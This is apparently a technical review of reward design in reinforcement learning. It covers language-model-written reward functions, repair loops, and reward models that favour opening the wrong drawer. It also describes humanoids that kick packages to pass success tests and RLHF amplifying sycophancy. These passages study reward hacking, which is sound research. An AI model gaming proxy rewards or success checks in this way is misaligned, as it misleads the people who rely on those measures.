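The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes in the short test of this function. The model then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before, and success rose to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and penalised the agent after 60 steps without movement. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes.

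Other functions are based on mistakes about the environment. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward, but some generated code treated the numbers as directions of travel. A bonus meant for moving left could then reward an agent for spinning on the spot.

Some functions also read information that does not exist. For example, the short program in the previous section reads `info["has_key"]`, but this version of Door Key stores what the agent holds in a field called `carrying`. The program would stop with an error, and somebody would notice. If it used the more cautious `info.get("has_key")`, it would keep running and the agent would never receive the key bonus.

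A bonus can also be too small to matter. If an agent sometimes reaches the goal for a reward near 1, the variation in that reward can obscure the effect of a key bonus of 0.01.

To see how common these faults were, the team labelled 49 functions from the repair logs:

| Main fault | Functions |
|---|---|
| Reward flooding | 23 |
| Misread variables or actions | 17 |
| Bonuses too small | 1 |
| Mixed or no clear fault | 8 |

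Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same 49 functions and agreed with the original labels on 35. It found all 17 misreadings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding, so the boundary of that category is partly a matter of judgement. The counts do not measure how often generated rewards fail, because all 49 functions had already gone to repair. They also depend on the mix of tasks, because the main fault was misreading in the grid worlds and flooding in the continuous-control tasks.

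Good documentation may prevent many of the misreadings. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol wrote success checks for 18 simulated robot tasks from the task instructions and a documented set of simulator functions. On 900 recorded episodes, four measures of agreement with the official checks ranged from 95.9% to 98.2%. A language model writing a success check has to interpret the environment correctly, but it doesn't have to decide how much each intermediate step is worth, so it avoids the main source of flooding.

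### Where generated rewards helped and where they did harm

The table gives average success rates in percent for ten of the environments.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Door Key 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
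| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Reacher (arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach (arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

Shaping helped most on tasks such as the larger Door Key grid, where the agent rarely reaches the goal by chance and the useful steps are easy to name. PPO already solved the 5×5 grid, so a generated reward could only make results worse, and rewards written in a single attempt did so on average. In FourRooms, an open layout with no key or door, every kind of shaping, including the hand-written one, scored below the sparse reward alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration. In BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom, success stayed below 1% with every reward.

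On LavaGap, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, the team first reported a success rate of 88.8% after repair, compared with 64.4% without shaping. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they corrected how they counted successes, and the rate after repair fell to 54.4%, below that of the unshaped reward. The rate after one attempt was 38.2%.

The effect of the curiosity bonus depended heavily on its weight. On the 5×5 grid, agents succeeded in about 15% of episodes when the weight was 0.1 and in all episodes when it was 0.01. On the 8×8 grid, adding the bonus to generated rewards cut the success rate from 58.3% to 0.1%.

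### An average that describes hardly any run

The 58.3% average success rate for single attempts on the 8×8 grid has a standard deviation of 47.3 points. Ten success rates with that average can have a standard deviation of at most about 52 points, and they come close to that limit only if nearly all are near 0% or 100%. The results therefore roughly match five or six good runs and four or five failures. A designer who trains one agent should expect it to open the door and reach the goal either almost always or almost never, rather than 58% of the time.

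Each of those runs used its own generated reward as well as its own random seed, so either could have caused the split. To separate them, the researchers trained agents on five generated rewards, each with the same five seeds. This gives a table of 25 success rates, with a row for each reward and a column for each seed. They estimated the variance due to the reward as

σ²_reward = (MS_reward − MS_rest) / 5

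where MS_reward is five times the variance of the five row averages, and MS_rest measures the variation that remains after allowing for differences between rows and between columns. If three rewards always led to 100% success and the other two always led to 0%, MS_reward would be 15,000 and MS_rest would be 0. The variance due to the reward would then be 3,000, which is all of the variance in the table, and the average of 60% would describe none of the 25 runs.

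The results for four tasks were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key 8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The remaining variation includes cases where a reward works with some seeds and not others. The intervals are wide because five rewards are a small sample, and the variance between rewards could have been quite different if one more of them had worked. But for the 8×8 grid, even at the low end of the interval, the reward accounts for two thirds of the variation.

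A separate comparison also supports this: the standard deviation was 0.3 points across ten seeds with one fixed reward, and 47.5 points across ten rewards with one fixed seed. The 0.3 comes from a single reward, and results with a borderline reward might depend more on the seed. Still, a designer whose agent fails on this task should probably write a new reward before trying another seed. On the other three tasks, it is less clear which to try first.

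Cardenoso and Caarls found large differences between searches using A2C on simulated robots, so the problem is not limited to PPO or grid worlds.

### What made the repairs work?

The improvement from 58.3% to 97.6% could have come from the diagnosis, having several attempts or extra training. Wang and colleagues tested these explanations on two of the hardest tasks that repair had improved. The table gives average success rates in percent.

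| Condition | Door Key 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, 4,500 episodes | 4.7 | 12.9 |
| One attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One attempt, 4,500 episodes | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Retries with numbers alone | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Retries with numbers and a fixed list of faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Best of three attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Full repair | 97.6 | 86.7 |

Repair uses up to 4,500 episodes, 1,500 for the short tests and 3,000 for the final training. Giving the extra episodes to a single generated reward made no difference on the 8×8 grid, as one would expect if more training can't fix a bad reward. In KeyCorridor, a maze of rooms with a locked door, the extra training raised success from 31.2% to 54.8%, so part of the apparent benefit of repair there came from training for longer.

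A success rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. In retries with numbers alone, the model saw its old code, the success rate and the mean reward, and was told only that the results were poor. Full repair did better than these retries by 29 points on the 8×8 grid, with a 95% interval of 8 to 54. In KeyCorridor, retries with numbers alone did no better than no shaping.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in robot tasks. They started from Eureka, which gives its model numerical training statistics, and added components one at a time. The test tasks were plugging in a charger and moving a package with a humanoid robot. The success rate was 0.50 with Eureka and 0.55 when each round also continued from the previous round's best policy. It rose to 0.83 when a vision-language model watched the trained robots and described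 their mistakes, and to 1.0 when the system also divided the task into subtasks. The largest improvement came from the descriptions, although these figures average only three seeds.

Much of the useful information in the grid worlds was the same for every failed reward. The fixed list of warnings covers step bonuses, confused action numbers and tiny bonuses, but does not show which of these the current function has. On the 8×8 grid, the average success rate was 87.6% with the fixed list and 97.6% when specific warnings were added, but one run accounts for nearly all of the difference. That run succeeded in 1% of episodes with the fixed list, while the other nine averaged about 97%. The corresponding run with specific warnings reached 100%, so these warnings may help in an occasional bad case. The experiment cannot rule out that the specific warnings have no effect in either task.

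In the main experiment, only the repair prompt contained the fixed list, and one item on it explains that action 0 means turning left. Part of the advantage of repair over a single attempt may therefore have come from this extra information.

The researchers therefore ran a fairer test, in which both the single attempt and repair started with the same full description of the interface and the same advice. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect of repair varied with the task and the model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Repair may still have a benefit that the test was too small to detect. If the standard deviation is still around 45 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 20 points, so the test would usually miss a real gain of 30 points.

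Choosing the best of several attempts is a strong alternative to repair. In UnlockPickup, the best of three attempts and full repair both averaged 24.3%. In KeyCorridor, the best of three reached 60.1%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to flaws the attempts shared. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) documents such overlap in Eureka, where candidates from one round can have different variable names but the same logic. However, the KeyCorridor result is weak evidence of shared flaws. If each attempt independently had a 31.2% chance of working, at least one of three would work 67% of the time, and a gap of 7 points is well within chance for ten runs. A small evolutionary search with four model calls and the same 4,500 episodes had higher averages than repair on both tasks where the team tried it.

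The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% also looks too high. One of the ten runs succeeded 19% of the time, another 50%, and the other eight averaged nearly 100%. When the team reran the standard procedure for other experiments, with three to five seeds each, the averages were 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. A single attempt with equal training reached 54.8%, so repair may help only a little in KeyCorridor. On the 8×8 grid, the reruns stayed above 90%.

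More information about the environment did not always lead to a better reward. Each grid world supplies short text messages about events, and removing them from KeyCorridor raised average success from 55.2% to 86.8% over five seeds. Some messages reported progress with irrelevant objects, and the model wrote overly specific bonuses for those events. The reruns varied enough that the difference could be partly luck.

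### False alarms about reward hacking

One automatic warning flags runs with a mean reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. The repair prompt for a flagged run includes a statement that the software has detected reward hacking. If the agent was only partway through learning the task, the language model may remove the bonuses the agent was learning from.

Removing this rule raised success from 71% to 100% in KeyCorridor, but only from 93% to 95% on the 8×8 grid. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but each average comes from only three seeds and can vary widely by chance. In the same experiment, removing a different warning, for agents that stop improving, should have changed nothing, because that warning applies only after 1,000 episodes and the test lasted 500. Yet success in KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%.

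Changing the threshold on mean reward didn't have a consistent effect either. As the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1.0, success rose from 80% to 94% and 99% on the 8×8 grid but fell from 74% to 53% and 48% in KeyCorridor. The threshold also depends on the reward's units, so dividing every reward by ten could prevent the warning without changing the agent's behaviour.

A longer test period gives a partly trained agent more time to start succeeding before the rule is applied. Average final success over three grid tasks was 62% with tests of 300 episodes, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800. Each task again had only three seeds, and much of the improvement came from KeyCorridor.

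The rule does not work in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where a simulated body has to move forward as fast as it can without falling or wasting effort. Neither task has an event that counts as success, so the software records a 0% success rate for every agent, even though mean rewards in HalfCheetah are around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, however well the agent moved, and the model responded by removing useful terms.

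The researchers replaced the warning with one based on the trend in returns. It reports a decline if the average return in the second half of the test is less than 90% of that in the first half, and stagnation if the two differ by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. In HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215 with the new warnings, 2,040 with the old ones and 2,190 with a single attempt, with standard deviations between 405 and 685.

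In Hopper, repair with the new warnings averaged 472, about the same as the 453 for agents trained without generated rewards. The agents without generated rewards reached 882 when they trained for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, so most of them had not trained long enough. The trend in returns also can't reveal reward hacking, because hacking raises returns too.

### Does the best reward change during training?

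A short test measures how a reward affects an agent early in training, but a different reward may be better once the agent is more skilled. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RHYVE* by copying a partly trained agent, including its critic and optimiser settings. They trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compared the copies on task success. Because the copies start out identical, differences in earlier training can't affect the comparison.

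The main task was a simulated arm opening a cabinet. The three candidate reward functions were handwritten and included a dense reward for early progress and one that stayed close to the task. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured the dense reward, but later the task-like reward consistently ranked first. Longer trial periods could reveal its advantage earlier, but they required more computation.

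The researchers then compared training schedules over eight seeds, using the benchmark's success score:

| Schedule | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward first, then an early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward first, then a switch twice as late | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The agent that switched early had the best peak and final scores, but it still lost more than half of its peak score by the end. The row with extra training shows the result of using the short trials' computation for ordinary training instead, which closed most of the gap in the peak score but none of the gap in the final score. Rescaling the task-like reward to match the size of the dense one raised the peak score only to 0.235, so the size of the rewards was not the main reason for the improvement.

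For rewards written by a language model, the benefit of an early switch depended on the set of candidates. The best candidate changed during training at a rate of 87.5% in a lightly edited set and 50% in a minimally filtered one. Switching early raised the highest score from 0.145 to 0.207 in the edited set and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the other. The set with fewer changes gained more, which suggests that a change in the ranking is not enough to predict a benefit. Wu and colleagues report only the highest scores for these sets, and most of such a gain may later disappear, as it did when the score for the task-like reward fell from 0.215 to 0.022.

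They also used some seeds to choose a schedule and tested it on five others. For the minimally filtered set, they chose the early switch, which scored 0.800. For the edited set, they chose not to switch, and the paper gives two different scores for that choice, 0.298 and 0.125.

Switching reward functions in response to recent results worked worse than never switching. Three automatic selectors had highest scores between 0.051 and 0.113, compared with 0.215 without switching. Each switch changes the returns that the critic has to predict, so frequent switching may leave the agent with a poor critic for much of its training.

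Only the cabinet task could show a difference between schedules, because every method reached the highest possible score in a ball-balancing task and none made meaningful progress in a cube-stacking task.

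## Can task success rise while the agent learns the wrong behaviour?

This report has so far used task success to detect a bad reward, but a success rate leaves out detail too. It groups all failures together, so it doesn't show which kinds are becoming more common. It also counts every success the same, however the agent reached it.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In 100 attempts, it succeeds 17 times, opens the upper drawer 14 times and opens neither 69 times. After training, the counts are 27, 25 and 48. The success rate has risen by ten points, but it doesn't reflect the 11 additional times the robot opened the wrong drawer.

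### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found almost these numbers with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm missed that target and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. These labels came from the simulator's record of drawer positions, which the learned rewards did not use.

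The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded 17.2% of the time. The researchers then trained it with PPO on scores from Robometer, a vision-language model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built to judge robot videos (*Robometer*, 2026). Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, and the reward for the whole attempt was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened, up to the required 54 mm.

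The researchers also tried Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards estimated progress at every step, and a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
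| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change in the control runs is within the margin of error. When the researchers added three more runs of each kind, wrong-object failures rose more in each of the eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight controls. The policy, optimiser and task were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

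Some of the extra successes were also dubious. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened both drawers, compared with about a quarter in the control runs.

The effect was smaller but in the same direction when training began from a different policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Over five runs, 302 test episodes that had failed in other ways before training became successes afterwards, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to wrong-object failure. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into either successes or wrong-object failures.

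The researchers then ran some of the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training on Robometer, the figures were 17.5% and 24.2%. After training on true drawer opening, they were 20.0% and 10.0%. The two trained policies differed by 14.2 points in how often they opened the wrong drawer, but the size of that gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Their success rates are too close to tell apart, so comparing success alone would not have shown that the Robometer-trained policy opened the wrong drawer more than twice as often.

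### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training on a reward model, a careful designer would test whether it scores successes higher than failures. There is some reason to trust such tests, since *RoboReward* reports that in three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it.

A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect scoring gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

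On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let λ be the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. A randomly chosen failure is one of these with probability λ, so

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other)

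The initial policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, which makes the overall AUROC 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With the other initial policy, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 between the two over all the attempts collected in that experiment. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

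Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. The researchers rescored stored videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". The average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, though it should have fallen sharply. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" lowered every group's average to about 0.01.

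This weakness is surprising, because Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on mismatched pairs of videos and instructions, with a target of zero progress when the video showed the wrong task. They also reported that RoboReward often gave its highest score for picking up the wrong object, and that training then reinforced the mistake. Perhaps most of Robometer's training pairs had more obvious mismatches than the wrong one of three drawers moving. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the same scene.

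### Why both outcomes become more common

The rise in both outcomes follows from the standard formula for training with a KL penalty. Let p₀(c) be the initial share of attempts with outcome c, p(c) the share after training and r(c) the reward. To keep the algebra short, assume that all attempts with the same outcome get the same reward. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

Σ p(c) r(c) − β Σ p(c) log( p(c) / p₀(c) )

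At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. Adding probability to outcome c changes the total at the rate r(c) − β log( p(c)/p₀(c) ), minus a constant that is the same for every outcome. These rates must therefore all be equal, and solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = p₀(c) × e^(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Each outcome keeps its initial share, multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then rescaled.

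Suppose the reward model gives 0.6 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for anything else, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Reward | e^(r/β) | Share × e^(r/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.564 | 30% |
| Upper drawer only | 14% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.465 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 45% |

Success rises by 13 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11, although the reward model never scores the wrong drawer above the right one. Both increases come from a drop in the other failures. If the upper drawer also scored 0.1, success would be higher, at 36%, wrong-drawer failures would fall to 11%, and other failures would make up the remaining 53%.

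When the penalty is strong, the formula reduces to the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts, which is 0.255 in this example. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so by this rule both outcomes should become more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. When the penalty is strong, agreement becomes more common if the reward model scores it higher on average than correcting the user.

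With a weak penalty, small differences at the top of the scale matter more. If the upper drawer earned 0.65 and β were 0.01, the formula would give a success rate below 1%. This classic fall in true performance also occurred in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined its movements. In one run with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

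The formula is an approximation for the main experiment, because PPO ran without a KL penalty towards the initial policy. It also can't predict behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The researchers reweighted the initial attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. For a classifier trained on true outcomes, it predicted a 33-point increase in success, about twice the measured 16. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

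### A prediction made before training

A correct forecast is stronger evidence for an explanation than a fit to known results. Luo and colleagues made forecasts for a second task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes.

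Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. When a decoy of nearly the same red as the target was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase. They predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped. They also predicted none with the target in the first position and a blue decoy in half of the episodes, because Robometer scored blue stacks very low and the policy had the same position preference with both decoys.

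| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted increase in wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two placements without an increase, success rose to 88% and 84%. Someone who had tested Robometer only there would have called it an excellent reward. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks in every placement.

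The same reasoning gives designers a check they can run before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the proposed reward. The check gives a warning if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. It took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted correctly for all nine combinations of policy, task and reward, and seven of those predictions came before training.

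It can be hard to decide what a wrong-object failure would replace, and the choice requires some knowledge of how the policy behaves. In the drawer task it could replace any other attempt, but in the stacking task it replaced a correct stack. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have given a false alarm for the swapped cubes, because wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already makes.

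### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

Once the check gives a warning, training more gently only slows the increase. Subtracting the score for the instruction "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction doesn't work either, because that difference is usually larger for wrong-object failures than for successes.

The researchers instead changed the pictures that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the eight frames and sends them to the same reward model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if no drawer moved. On the initial policy's attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

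Training on the new scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9. Training on true drawer opening had about the same effect. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the repaired policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

Redrawing the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, did much worse. The initial policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut the number of successes to 25.

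The repair needs a simulator during training, though the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It would also work poorly for tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as an obstacle. The reward model gets no information about what happened to the other objects, so it can't penalise a robot that opens both drawers. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with true drawer opening.

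### Success reached in the wrong way

A more detailed count of failures would have revealed the problem in the drawer task, but it can't reveal unwanted behaviour in runs that count as successes. Lee and colleagues studied this in a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success test does not check how the package gets there. Eureka, which improves reward code using numerical feedback, produced humanoids that kicked or threw the package and had a 95% success rate.

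The team's own system, Reward Design Agent, searches in rounds as Eureka does, but GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks. In each round, GPT-5 uses images of the trained policies to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 rewrites both the code and the description of the subtask that went wrong.

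In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5, and its feedback was that the reward for moving forward had outweighed the one for hand contact. The new code multiplied the forward reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, a forward reward of 0.6 shrinks to 0.06, so pushing with one hand or the torso earns almost no forward reward.

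Another model, GPT-4.1, used videos to rate how well the final policies followed instructions. The team converted the ratings from a five-point scale to scores between 0 and 1. The averages were as follows.

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Following instructions | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
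| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Following instructions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

On the package task, both systems nearly always succeeded, but their instruction scores were 0.67 and 0.29. On a tabletop task that involved standing a peg upright, both always succeeded, but their instruction scores were 1.00 and 0.46.

Reward Design Agent had clearly lower success than Eureka on four of the 16 tasks. A stricter reward may lower success by ruling out an easy shortcut, which could explain the result for pushing an object (0.67 against 0.80). That explanation does not fit stacking a cube or inserting a peg, where Reward Design Agent's policies also followed the instructions less well. Its rewards for those tasks were probably worse, although with three seeds per task, a single bad run can lower the average by a third.

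The fourth task, a basketball layup, casts doubt on the judge, GPT-4.1, which gave Reward Design Agent's policies a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction even though their success rate was zero. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. Without this task, Reward Design Agent's lead on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 (0.70 against 0.47) to 0.14 (0.60 against 0.46).

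The wider evidence on such judges is mixed. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human labels of success or failure on 78 of 100 real robot videos. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports 82.9% agreement with people on which of two robot videos was better. But *RoboWorM* (2026) found that vision-language models struggled with fine spatial and physical detail in generated robot videos, and in *RoboReward*, GPT-5's average error was 0.81 on a five-point scale.

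Random mistakes by the judge would not undermine the comparison, because they would make the difference between two systems look smaller than it is. If the judge misclassified 22% of both successes and failures, a real difference of 50 points would appear as 28 points. Shared mistakes are more worrying, as they are when one model writes both the reward and the success test. The team used GPT-4.1 as the final judge to reduce this risk, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, and the main results include no human ratings.

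A designer would not need a judge to tell whether the humanoid had pushed or thrown the package. The simulator records where the hands are, so a short program could count the deliveries in which both hands stayed on the package.

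## Can a reward function be judged before an agent is trained on it?

Training an agent is a slow and expensive way to find out that its reward was bad, so researchers have looked for tests that a designer can run on the reward itself. Such a test has to predict

J_true( A(R, π₀) )

where R is the proxy reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and A(R, π₀) is the policy that training algorithm A produces from them. Many tests look only at R. They can't be right in every case, because some rewards work with one algorithm and fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found in Hungry Thirsty. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the true return that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy.

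### Average error

The simplest test compares the proxy with the true reward on a sample of data and averages the differences. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a true reward of 0.9 and a harmful one with a true reward of 0, and the harmful action makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model scores the safe action correctly but gives the harmful one a score of 1. The average error is only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, but a policy that maximises this score takes the harmful action every time, with a regret of 0.9.

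The average prediction error weights each error by how common the action is in the data, but training changes how often the agent takes each action. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), addresses this problem, and Luo and colleagues cite it for the result that a small prediction error can occur alongside high regret. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply.

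A small average error limits regret if the data cover every action well enough. In a one-step choice, let E be the average error and m the smallest share of the data that any action has. The errors on any two actions then add up to at most E/m, so the regret can't exceed E/m. In the example, this limit is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. A language model can write so many different answers that m is practically zero and the limit is useless.

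A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can help. If the starting policy takes the harmful action 0.1% of the time, the KL penalty formula from the drawer example predicts that the trained policy will take it 0.27% of the time with β = 0.1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty, β = 0.1, works only because the action was rare, so it would suppress a rare action that really was worth 1 just as much.

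Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on what any such method can do. They studied a system that samples answers from a base policy and uses an imperfect reward model to pick one. Let ε² be the model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers. Let C be the average ratio of an answer's probability under a better policy to its probability under the base policy, taken over the better policy's answers. (C equals 1 plus the χ² of the earlier section.) For any selection method and any achievable limit on C of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret compared with the better policy is at least

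¼ √( C ε² )

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, that is 0.08. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers can do much worse, because a larger N gives more chances to find an answer that the model scores too highly. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell. Huang and colleagues' alternative, which uses a chi-squared penalty, matches the best possible guarantee and doesn't get worse as N grows, but it can't remove the lower limit.

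Average error also depends on the units of the reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large number creates a large error without changing the ranking of policies. More dangerously, the error can be small when the ranking is wrong. If the true reward always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a proxy with every sign reversed has an error of at most 0.02 but ranks the policies in reverse order.

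### Ranking accuracy

For learned reward models, researchers usually report ranking accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It needs only preference labels, and rescaling the reward doesn't affect it.

A reward model's accuracy is often a poor guide to the results of training. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models that PPO trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring one. Across the eight, the correlation between accuracy and PPO score was −0.22. The PPO scores are so close that their order may be due to chance, but a 13-point range in accuracy made no visible difference to them.

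The choice of answer pairs matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports GRPO training with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with performance after training, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a score that also checks the reasoning. In both papers the new measure did better, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat these tests.

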